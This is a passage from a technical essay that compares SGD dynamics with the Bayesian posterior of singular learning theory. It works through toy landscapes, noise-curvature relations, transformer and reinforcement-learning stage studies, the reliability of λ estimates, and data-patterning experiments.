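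Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to this limit, or that one can join the processes on the separate groups into a single process. The theorem also concerns a fixed dataset and a temperature that goes to zero, whereas singular learning theory concerns the population loss and a growing dataset. Like Watanabe's theory, it requires an analytic loss. The largest limitation for SGD is that the method relies on isotropic noise. He says that noise with covariance H, which the models above have on the valley floor, is of particular interest but that his method does not directly cover it.

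### Drift along a smooth valley

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, allow any noise covariance but assume a smoother valley, where the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction leading away from it. They prove that as the learning rate η goes to zero, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to a random process on that surface.

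Noise across the valley can cause movement along it. Within about 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, SGD settles into fluctuations of size √η around the valley floor. The first-order part of the gradient pulls it straight back to the floor, but the second-order terms also push it along the floor by about η² per step. Nothing opposes this movement, so it adds up to a noticeable distance after 1/η² steps. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) also finds that random batches, label noise and SGLD produce no movement in the limit unless one speeds up time in this way.

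The direction of the drift depends on the noise. Under isotropic noise, the run wanders randomly along the valley and also drifts towards points where the product of the nonzero curvatures is smaller. This agrees with the posterior, whose density along a smooth valley is inversely proportional to the square root of that product. If the noise covariance is c·H, the random wandering disappears, and in the limit the run moves by

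−(c/4)·∇Tr(H)

per unit of time, where one unit is 1/η² steps and the gradient is taken along the valley. It therefore reduces the sum of the curvatures instead of their product.

These two drifts can point in opposite directions. For example, a valley might have position s between 0 and 1 and two directions across it, with curvatures 1 + 4s and (1 − s)⁴. From s = 0 to s = 1, the sum of the curvatures rises from 2 to 5, while their product falls from 1 to 0. Isotropic noise favours the lower product at s = 1, where λ is 3/4 instead of 1. Noise with covariance c·H moves the run to the lower sum at s = 0, away from the more degenerate point. Lower total curvature often comes with lower λ, but in this example it comes with higher λ.

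### SGD on four small landscapes

Corlouer ran SGD on four choices of Q, two with a single parameter and two with a valley. The post's λ is twice the standard value, but the table uses the standard definition. The table's third column gives the factor by which, according to Watanabe's formula, the posterior odds in favour of the more degenerate solution grow with n.

| Q² | λ | Growth of the odds | SGD |
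|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | n^(1/4) | Almost all runs move to w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | n^(1/12) | No run leaves −w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | n^(1/6) | Runs drift slowly towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin | log n | Runs stop on the line |

In the first landscape, a barrier separates the two minima. Corlouer set w₀ = 1.8 and started 10,000 runs at random points between the minima, using 10,000 data points, a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01. The number of runs near −w₀ fell exponentially, and within 500 steps almost all runs had reached the more degenerate minimum.

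The size of the steps explains this better than the posterior's preference does. The barrier is about 24 high, and with these settings the escape formula of Xie and colleagues from the previous section contains e raised to a power above 500, so no run should escape. But the formula assumes very small steps, and these steps are large. The curvature at −w₀ is 16w₀⁴, or about 168, so η times the curvature is 1.7, and a gradient step carries the run past the minimum to the other side. If the product exceeded 2, each step would end further away than the last. The gradient formula in the post is twice as large as its loss implies. If the code used that formula, the product was 3.4, and runs would have left the sharp minimum even without noise.

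Corlouer's other measurements fit this explanation. The learning rate and the sharpness of the minimum affected escape most, and the batch size had only a small effect. Runs escaped when w₀ was above about 1.6. Moving the minima further apart made escape easier, although the barrier doubles in height between w₀ = 1.6 and w₀ = 1.8. Corlouer suggests that a rare batch first pushes the run up the side of the valley, where the gradient is so large that the next step may carry it over the barrier.

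In the second landscape, both minima have zero curvature, so neither the noise nor the step size drives a run out of either one. Adding momentum did not change this. More runs ended at w₀, but only because more of them started on its side of the barrier. The difference from the posterior is modest, because the posterior favors w₀ only weakly. The posterior odds for w₀ grow as n^(1/12), so doubling them takes 4,096 times as much data. For w₀ = 1 and a flat prior, the posterior gives w₀ about 79% of the weight at 10,000 examples and 84% at a million. If SGD runs start uniformly between the minima, 60% start on the side of w₀.

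### One valley that lets SGD move and one that does not

The third landscape has no barrier. Its floor is the line w₁ = 0, and Corlouer started 1,000 runs at random points on it. The runs zigzagged across the line and drifted towards the origin, but they slowed down and had not reached it after 5,000 steps.

The theory of Li, Wang and Arora gives the speed. Near the line, the loss is about ½w₁²w₂⁴. The curvature across the valley and the variance of the single-example noise are both w₂⁴, so w₁ fluctuates with variance η/(2b) wherever the run is. The slope along the valley is 2w₁²w₂³, which averages to w₂³·η/b. Each step therefore changes w₂ by

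−(η²/b)·w₂³

on average. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, a run that starts at w₂ = 1 needs about 300,000 steps to reach 0.5 and about 10 million to reach 0.1. It always moves towards the smaller λ, but the curvature that drives it fades as it gets closer.

Isotropic noise does not fade in this way, and under it the slow variable w₂ becomes a Bessel process of dimension −1. Langevin dynamics at a temperature of η/(2b), with the same learning rate, would take about 200,000 steps on average to get from w₂ = 1 to near the origin. Corlouer conjectures that, given infinite time, SGD and the posterior both concentrate entirely at the origin. That is plausible for this valley, but we can infer little from it about runs of ordinary length.

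In the fourth landscape, Q is about w₁²w₂² near the line, so ∇Q is zero everywhere on it. A run that starts on the line cannot move, because every example's gradient is zero there. A run that starts beside the line moves towards it and stops. All its steps point along ∇Q, so when they are small the run stays close to a fixed curve. From w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, this curve leads to w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≈ 0.89. Corlouer measured the runs' distance from the origin, which stayed constant.

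λ is 1/4 both at the origin and on the rest of the line, although the post presents SGD's behavior here as a failure to find the most degenerate point. Away from the origin, the loss grows as w₁⁴, which gives 1/4. At the origin, the loss in polar coordinates is r⁸cos⁴θ. The factor r⁸ gives 2/8 = 1/4, because area in polar coordinates contributes another factor of r, and cos⁴θ also gives 1/4. Since the two exponents are equal and meet at a point, λ is unchanged and the multiplicity rises to 2.

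The posterior's concentration at the origin is therefore only logarithmic. Its density along the line is roughly proportional to 1/|w₂|, except very close to the origin, where it levels off. With 5,000 examples, as in Corlouer's plot of the posterior, the density at the origin is about 2.8 times the density at w₂ = 1.

Isotropic noise would still behave differently from SGD here. The Bessel process has dimension zero, and in the limit of zero temperature it reaches the origin and stops. At a realistic temperature, it would keep wandering along the line and spend somewhat more time near the origin, consistent with the posterior's slight concentration there. SGD stays at the point where it first reaches the line, so the distribution of its final positions depends on where the runs started.

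### How noise can hold a run in place

Neural networks commonly have points where every example's gradient is zero in some directions. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant set as a set of parameters that SGD never leaves once inside, whatever the batches. The parameters that make two hidden units identical, as in the section on saddle points, form an invariant set. So do the parameters for which a unit's weights and bias are all zero, provided its activation function is zero at zero. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 4,950 invariant sets of the first kind, one for each pair of units, and 100 of the second, one for each unit.

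Noise can also attract a run to such a set. Near an invariant set, the noise is often proportional to the distance from it, so each step multiplies the distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average distance stays the same, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.99, so the typical distance shrinks towards zero. With a single parameter θ and an invariant set at θ = 0, Chen, Kunin and colleagues show that SGD's continuous approximation is attracted to it if

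L″(0) + ½·D″(0) > 0

where D is half the noise variance per unit of time and is proportional to η/b. The curvature L″ can be negative. Strong enough noise can therefore keep a run at a saddle, or even at a local maximum of the loss.

Gradient noise can therefore prevent SGD from making transitions that look easy from the shape of the loss. One example is the two-layer linear network from the section on saddle points, with one mode of strength s and label noise of variance 1. Close to the origin, the gradient multiplies the weights by about 1 + ηs per step, and the noise multiplies their typical size by about 1 − η²/(2b). If s is below η/(2b), the noise shrinks the weights faster than the gradient grows them, and the network never learns the mode. With η = 0.1 and single-example batches, this threshold is 0.05. For a mode of strength 0.02 and a prior variance of 1, the peak of the posterior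 leaves the origin at n = 50, but SGD with these settings stays there. With batches of ten, the threshold falls to 0.005 and SGD learns the mode.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues also found invariant sets that attract SGD in trained deep networks, and these networks had vanishing or redundant units. Such units usually make a solution more degenerate. The noise can thus favour simple solutions, as the posterior does at small sample sizes n, but it can keep doing so at values of n where the posterior has shifted to a more complex solution.

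### Whether the noise follows the curvature in larger networks

The equality of C and H on the valley floor depends on the model being linear in x. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the noise in larger networks as extremely anisotropic, with a covariance closely aligned with the curvature. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves, for the model it analyses, that the noise variance in any direction is proportional, up to constants, to the curvature in that direction. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a positive correlation between noise and curvature in several layers of diffusion models.

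But a positive correlation is weaker than proportionality. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that the usual argument for C = H requires the network's probabilities to match the data exactly. Because the training labels are fixed, a classifier would have to give every correct label a probability of one, which requires infinitely large weights. For fully connected layers, they derive that the noise covariance C depends on the average squared curvature of the individual examples, while H is their average curvature.

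In their experiments, the noise variance in each layer grew roughly as a power γ of the curvature. γ was close to 1 for squared error and above 1 for cross-entropy. They prove that γ must lie between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law fits. The noise and the curvature also had nearly the same axes. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in different curvature directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation.

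If γ is above 1, SGD gets stuck even more easily along nearly flat directions than in Corlouer's models. A direction with a hundredth of the curvature of another has a hundredth of its noise variance when γ = 1, but only a ten-thousandth when γ = 2. The relation of Zhang, Yang and Tu also allows SGD to have noise in a direction that looks degenerate. For example, if half the examples have curvature 1 in some direction and half have curvature −1, the average loss is flat there, but the average squared curvature is 1. Such noise cannot occur along a symmetry such as rescaling a ReLU unit, where every example's loss is flat.

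### Label noise, momentum and weight decay

Once a network fits all its training data exactly, the batch noise vanishes, but label noise can keep the drift going. The experimenter adds a fresh random error to the label at each step, so the gradient keeps fluctuating. On the valley floor, this noise has a covariance proportional to H, and the drift reduces the total curvature. Li, Wang and Arora apply this to a regression problem in which only κ of d inputs matter, using a model that squares its parameters. SGD with label noise finds the right solution with about κ·log d examples, even when it starts from weights where gradient descent would need about d examples.

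Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion found a similar contrast in two-layer linear networks in *SGD vs GD*. Continuous-time gradient descent preserves the rank of the starting weights, while SGD with label noise lowers it from any starting point. In these networks, lower rank usually goes with a smaller λ. Label noise can therefore move a training run towards solutions where the posterior concentrates, but the example with two curvatures shows that it does not always do so.

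Momentum speeds up the drift without changing its direction. For small steps, a momentum of m acts like a learning rate 1/(1 − m) times as large. The drift grows as the square of the learning rate, so a momentum of 0.9 makes a run in the third landscape drift about 100 times as fast. Momentum has no such effect in the fourth landscape, where the drift is zero. Larger learning rates also speed up the drift, but they make the sharpest parts of a valley unstable. With η = 0.01, a run in the third landscape cannot settle where |w₂| is above about 3.8. For discrete steps within the stable range, *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proves that SGD near a minimum has a unique steady-state covariance in the directions in which the loss curves, but its analysis does not determine what happens in the flat directions.

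Weight decay has a larger effect than any of these because it adds a slope along the valley floor. Weight decay of strength γ moves w₂ by −ηγw₂ per step. With γ = 0.01, η = 0.01 and batches of 20, this is 20 times the noise drift at w₂ = 1 in the third landscape. In the fourth, it gets the stuck run moving and halves w₂ about every 7,000 steps. But the run reaches the origin only because the most degenerate point happens to have the smallest weights. If that point were at w₂ = 3, weight decay would pull the run away from it. In Larsson's theory, weight decay likewise adds a drift along the zero set without removing the pull towards more singular groups.

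Weight decay may also shorten the time to equilibrium in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the activity of the units. *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) discusses a conjecture that such networks equilibrate in about 1/(ηγ) steps, rather than exponentially many in 1/(ηγ). With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and weight decay of γ = 0.0005, that is about 20,000 steps, which ordinary training easily exceeds. SGD's own noise would still determine this equilibrium, so it might not weight the phases as the posterior does.

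## What transformers and reinforcement learning agents show

In the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues could sample the posterior at many sample sizes and compare it with training runs. For networks with millions of parameters, researchers use a substitute that takes less computation. They save checkpoints (copies of the parameters during training), estimate λ at some of them, and check whether λ rises as the loss drops, as the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis predicts. Three studies have done this for transformers and for a reinforcement learning agent, but none sampled the posterior at different sample sizes.

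The saddle account also predicts that a network becomes more complex as its loss falls, so a stepwise rise in λ during one run fits both accounts. Other results distinguish them better: stages in which λ falls, a solution that training reaches and then leaves, and a sequence of phases that we can check against the free energy formula.

### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers. The first, a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The second, with about 50,000 parameters, learned in-context linear regression. Each input sequence for this task contains pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network has to predict the next y. The rule changes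 from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs.

They estimated λ throughout both runs and divided training into stages at the points where the smoothed λ curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in what the networks did.

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short sequences and starts to use position |
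| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the preceding token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Completes the induction circuit |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Ignores the pairs and predicts zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the pairs |
| LR3, LR4 | 40,000–320,000 | Improves on typical inputs, gets worse on unusually large ones |

Each run also had a fifth stage, in which they found no significant change. Runs with five different random seeds produced similar stages.

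The λ curve shows stage boundaries that simpler measures miss. The language model's boundaries are not clearly visible in its loss, and in the regression model two standard measures of curvature detected only one of the four. But the evidence for phases is weaker than in the toy model, where each plateau lay at the loss of a known critical point. In the transformers, the position of a boundary depends on how much one smooths the curve and how level it has to be to count as a boundary, and Hoogland and colleagues do not show that the network is near a critical point there. They also searched for matching changes after drawing the boundaries. A network changes throughout training, so one would expect some matches by chance, although the appearance of induction heads within a single stage is harder to dismiss as chance.

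### When the loss and λ fall together

The estimated λ fell during LM3 and again throughout LR3 and LR4, while the regression model was still improving on typical sequences. Hoogland and colleagues note that neither saddle-to-saddle theory nor the usual kind of Bayesian transition predicts this, and they call a full explanation an open problem.

Such a stage is hard to explain if it is a transition from phase A to phase B. When the loss L and λ both fall, only a difference Δc in the constant terms of the free energy can keep the posterior in A for a while. For example, with ΔL = −0.001 and Δλ = −5, a transition at 12,700 examples requires Δc to be about 60. If the prior alone accounted for this, its density at A would have to be e⁶⁰ times its density at B.

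In the regression model, the prior may well favour B instead. During LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of the weights in the last normalisation layer shrank to zero. A Gaussian prior centred on zero favours small weights, so it would favour the later phase unless other weights grew enough to compensate.

The constant also depends on how steeply the loss rises around each phase. B could have more degenerate directions than A, but if the loss rises much more steeply in its remaining directions, B would occupy less volume until n is large. The multiplicity term, −(m−1)·log log n, is a less likely explanation. At 12,700 examples, log log n is only about 2.2, so A's multiplicity would have to exceed B's by about 27 to contribute 60.

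Hoogland and colleagues mention that lower-order terms may matter but do not measure them. Without those measurements, one can reconcile any fall in λ with the antecedent hypothesis by assuming a large enough constant. A repeated transition in which both loss and λ fall would have been the clearest counterexample in the toy model, but it would not be conclusive in a network of this size.

These stages may also not be transitions between phases, because gradient noise and weight decay can move a run along a valley towards points with a smaller λ, as the previous section described. The collapse in the regression model looks like an example. If a normalisation weight and the output weights that read from it are all zero, and the layer adds no bias there, none of them receives a gradient, so they stay at zero. Invariant sets of this kind can attract SGD, and the output weights did collapse at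 about the same time as the normalisation weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in λ, because the network's output stops depending on many of its parameters. Repeating the run with larger batches and without weight decay would show whether the fall depends on gradient noise or weight decay.

### A solution that appears and then fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of task but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list of M. A network can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule to noisy data, which works for any rule. It can also memorise the list and weight each rule by how well it fits the pairs so far. For any finite M, memorising gives the lower loss on the training task, but it fails on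 new rules.

Researchers trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 rules, and on an unlimited supply of rules. Each rule had eight coefficients, and each sequence had 16 pairs. With very short lists, the networks went straight to memorising. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new rules fell and then rose. With 362 or more rules, they reached ridge regression and stayed there. Networks trained on 182 or 256 rules ended in between.

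Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. Ridge regression has a higher loss than memorising, but it also has a smaller λ for all except very short lists. The formula therefore gives a lower free energy for ridge regression at first and for memorising later. A longer list narrows the gap in loss and widens the gap in λ, which delays the switch.

The estimates of λ partly support this. For networks that ended up memorising, λ increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the list length where the temporary solution began to appear. But λ stopped increasing above M = 32, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks had memorised the rules only approximately. Their main analysis estimates λ only for fully trained networks, not for networks passing through ridge regression. They instead use the λ of networks that stayed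 at ridge regression, but those networks had trained on longer lists, and λ depends on the data.

This is still better evidence than a staircase. A preference for low loss alone would not explain why ridge regression appears, and a preference for simplicity alone would not explain why it disappears. But a difference in learning speed could explain both. Every sequence helps a network learn ridge regression, while only one in M helps it memorise a particular rule. Carroll and colleagues cite Nguyen and Reddy's model of a related classification task, in which the network learns to use the context faster than it memorises labels, then loses the ability to use the context because of targeted regularisation.

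The free energy formula also predicts that ridge regression will eventually be replaced for any finite number of rules M, but with 362 or more rules it never was. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons: too few parameters, too little training, a loss of the ability to change late in training, or a real difference between training and the posterior.

A rough calculation makes too little training a less convincing explanation. After four pairs, ridge regression has determined about four of the rule's eight dimensions, and each of the others adds about 1 to its expected squared error. Four pairs are usually enough to pick the right rule from a list of 362, so the memorising solution's error, excluding noise, is already well below 1. Averaged over all 16 positions, the two losses differ by more than 0.5. Storing 362 rules takes 2,896 numbers. If each number added 1/2 to λ, the posterior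 would switch to memorising by about 30,000 sequences, and transformers are usually trained on far more.

So either these networks could not represent the memorising solution accurately, or training missed a transition that the posterior would have made early. The antecedent hypothesis allows SGD to miss transitions that the posterior makes, but if SGD misses one, the trade-off between loss and λ does not determine where training ends.

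### Three policies in a gridworld

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its regret is the difference between the best achievable expected reward and its own. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends singular learning theory to this setting by defining a generalised posterior over policies:

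p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·G_n(w))

Here G_n(w) estimates the regret of the policy with parameters w from n recorded episodes. Earlier versions of the agent produced these episodes, so a plain average would measure the regret of the earlier policies. The estimate therefore multiplies each episode's regret by the ratio of its probability under w to its probability under the policy that produced it.

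Because regret is not a likelihood, the paper derives this posterior from the principle that probability should be proportional to e^(−cost), not from Bayes' rule. The sample size therefore has no natural unit. Doubling every reward doubles every difference in regret and roughly halves the critical sample sizes, but doesn't change the best policy.

The paper proves that Watanabe's formula holds for this posterior, with regret in place of loss, if no possible episode earns more than an optimal policy earns on average from the same starting point. Environments without randomness satisfy this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy, but a typical network gives every action some probability, so it can only approach one. For phases that are only locally optimal, the proof needs a further condition that one has to check case by case.

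The experiments use a grid of 11 × 11 open cells in which a mouse has to find cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random cell in the others. A caption for the example run gives the share of corner episodes as about a third, but the stated settings imply about 40%. With these settings, the paper estimated λ for 25 agents. The regrets in the table are for ideal versions of the three policies and can be calculated from the layout of the grid, ignoring the time limit.

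| Phase | Policy | Mean estimate of λ (standard deviation) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 (5.7) | 0.51 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 (47.0) | 0.37 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 (85.2) | 0 |

The regret fell and λ rose, each in two steps, as the paper had predicted. Late in phase 3, λ drifted down in every run while the regret hardly changed. The paper attributes the drift to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

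The transitions fail the stricter slope condition from the section on the antecedent hypothesis. From phase 1 to phase 2, the regret falls by 0.14 and λ rises by 98. From phase 2 to phase 3, the regret falls by 0.37 and λ rises by 203, so the second step reduces regret more per unit of λ than the first. With equal constants, the free energies cross at about 6,100 episodes for the first transition and 4,600 for the second, so both transitions have antecedents but in the wrong order. Phase 3 would overtake phase 1 directly at about 5,000 episodes, and phase 2 would never have the lowest free energy, yet the agents typically spent a long time in phase 2.

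These numbers are too uncertain to refute the claim about order. If the λ of phase 2 were below about 110 instead of 126, the order would be right. A difference of about 140 in the constants would also make it right, and a difference that large is not implausible for phases whose λ values differ by hundreds.

The time training takes to switch phases also does not follow the formula. As the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese rises from 40% to 70%, phase 2's advantage in regret over phase 1 grows from about 0.12 to 0.15. If λ stays the same, the posterior should then switch with about a quarter fewer episodes. But training switches later as the share rises, at about 850 steps for 40% and 1,060 steps for 70%, according to a line the paper fitted to its training runs.

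The formula agrees better with the runs in which the agent discounted future rewards by 1% per step instead of 2% and at least 60% of the episodes were random. These runs went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, and the formula predicts that phase 2 is never the most probable phase at those settings. But it predicts the same for the settings in the table, which were chosen because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions.

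### What the estimates measure away from a minimum

All of these comparisons depend on the estimator of λ. Researchers have checked it against known values at minima, not at checkpoints in the middle of training. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they apply the estimator outside its theoretical conditions, but report that it gives stable results if the penalty keeping the random walk near the checkpoint is strong enough.

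A simple loss shows what a strong penalty does. Suppose the loss rises as hu²/2 with the distance u from the checkpoint in some direction. That direction should contribute 1/2 to λ for any positive curvature h. With a penalty of strength γ, it contributes

nβh / (2·(nβh + γ))

to the estimate. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues report settings that correspond to nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. A direction with a curvature of 4.6 then contributes 1/4, and one with a curvature of 0.046 contributes only 0.005. With these settings, the estimator mostly counts steep directions. The estimate can therefore fall because some directions became less steep, even if none became degenerate and the true λ stayed the same.

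A different error occurs if the loss is still falling at the checkpoint, because the walk drifts downhill. A slope of g in an otherwise flat direction changes the estimate by −(nβg)²/γ, so with the same settings, a slope of 1 lowers it by 4.7. A stronger penalty reduces this error but makes the estimator ignore more of the shallow directions. Stable estimates throughout training are therefore not evidence that they are accurate.

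Random error is a smaller problem. In the regression model, repeating the estimate with different random numbers gave a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training. For their curves, Hoogland and colleagues used the same random numbers at every checkpoint, which smoothed the curves without changing their overall shape. They also warn that settings that work at the end of training can make the estimate diverge at earlier checkpoints.

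They also sampled at a much higher temperature than the usual choice in the theory, nβ = n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. They replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. An estimate of 22 therefore means the loss rose by about 1 on average during the walk. That is a large change for a language model, but the exponent λ describes the limit of very small changes in loss.

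The reinforcement learning estimates have the same problem. With nβ = 1,000, the estimate of 329 for phase 3 means that the regret rose by an average of 0.33 during the walk. An ideal phase 2 policy has a regret of 0.37, so the policies visited on the walk around a nearly optimal policy were, on average, almost as bad as those of the previous phase. The estimates probably do show that random changes damage later policies more easily, but they are doubtful as values of λ for the free energy formula, and so are the critical sample sizes calculated from them.

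### The local Bayesian model of a checkpoint

Some recent work studies the estimator's sampling distribution itself. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) calls it the local Bayesian model of a checkpoint. It is a posterior whose prior is a Gaussian centred on the checkpoint's parameters, so it describes only networks close to the trained one.

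This assumes less about SGD than the claim that SGD samples the posterior, because SGD only has to supply the centre of the local model. But the local model does not explain why training reached this region or show whether the full posterior gives the region any weight. The approach still assumes that the loss surface near a checkpoint reflects how the network works, even if the checkpoint is not a minimum. Hitchcock and colleagues support this assumption by citing tests of the estimator and earlier studies that found the approach useful.

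The local model can also be used to predict the results of new training runs, which is a harder test. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16 × 16 grids in which the occupied cells connect the bottom to the top. They used the local model to measure how a shift in the density of occupied cells would affect the network's loss. The results suggested that connectedness is easier to learn from sparser grids. When they trained new networks, those trained on more of the sparse grids did learn it faster.

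Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used similar measurements to choose training data that would favour one solution over another. Their method assumes that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, an assumption they call a hypothesis and not a theorem.

Their clearest test uses strings of parentheses, which a transformer has to classify as correctly nested or not. They left strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order out of the training data, so a network could fit that data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because networks that check the nesting classify nearly all of them correctly and networks that count get nearly all of them wrong.

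Since both rules fit perfectly, the posterior should favour the one with the smaller λ. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the λ of one rule but not the other, and built two modified datasets from them. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, combining ten random starts with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
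|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Raise the λ of nesting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Raise the λ of counting | 0.497 |

Both changes shifted training in the intended direction. The first also changed λ as planned. The second was meant to raise the λ of networks that count, but it lowered the estimated λ of all the networks, especially those that check the nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes small changes to the data, may not work for changes this large.

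Changing the data and predicting the result tests the Bayesian account better than watching λ rise during one run. But strings that make the nesting rule harder to satisfy precisely could also make gradient descent learn the rule more slowly, even if SGD has nothing to do with a posterior.

The proportions are harder to reconcile with the posterior. Mean accuracy on the original data was 0.310, so roughly 31% of the networks probably learned to check the nesting, and the odds in favour of counting were about 2.2 to 1. With equal losses and constants, the posterior odds are n raised to the difference in λ. For 10,000 examples, odds of 2.2 require a difference of only about 0.09. Two such different algorithms are unlikely to have values of λ this close, but the difference could be larger if unequal constants offset it.
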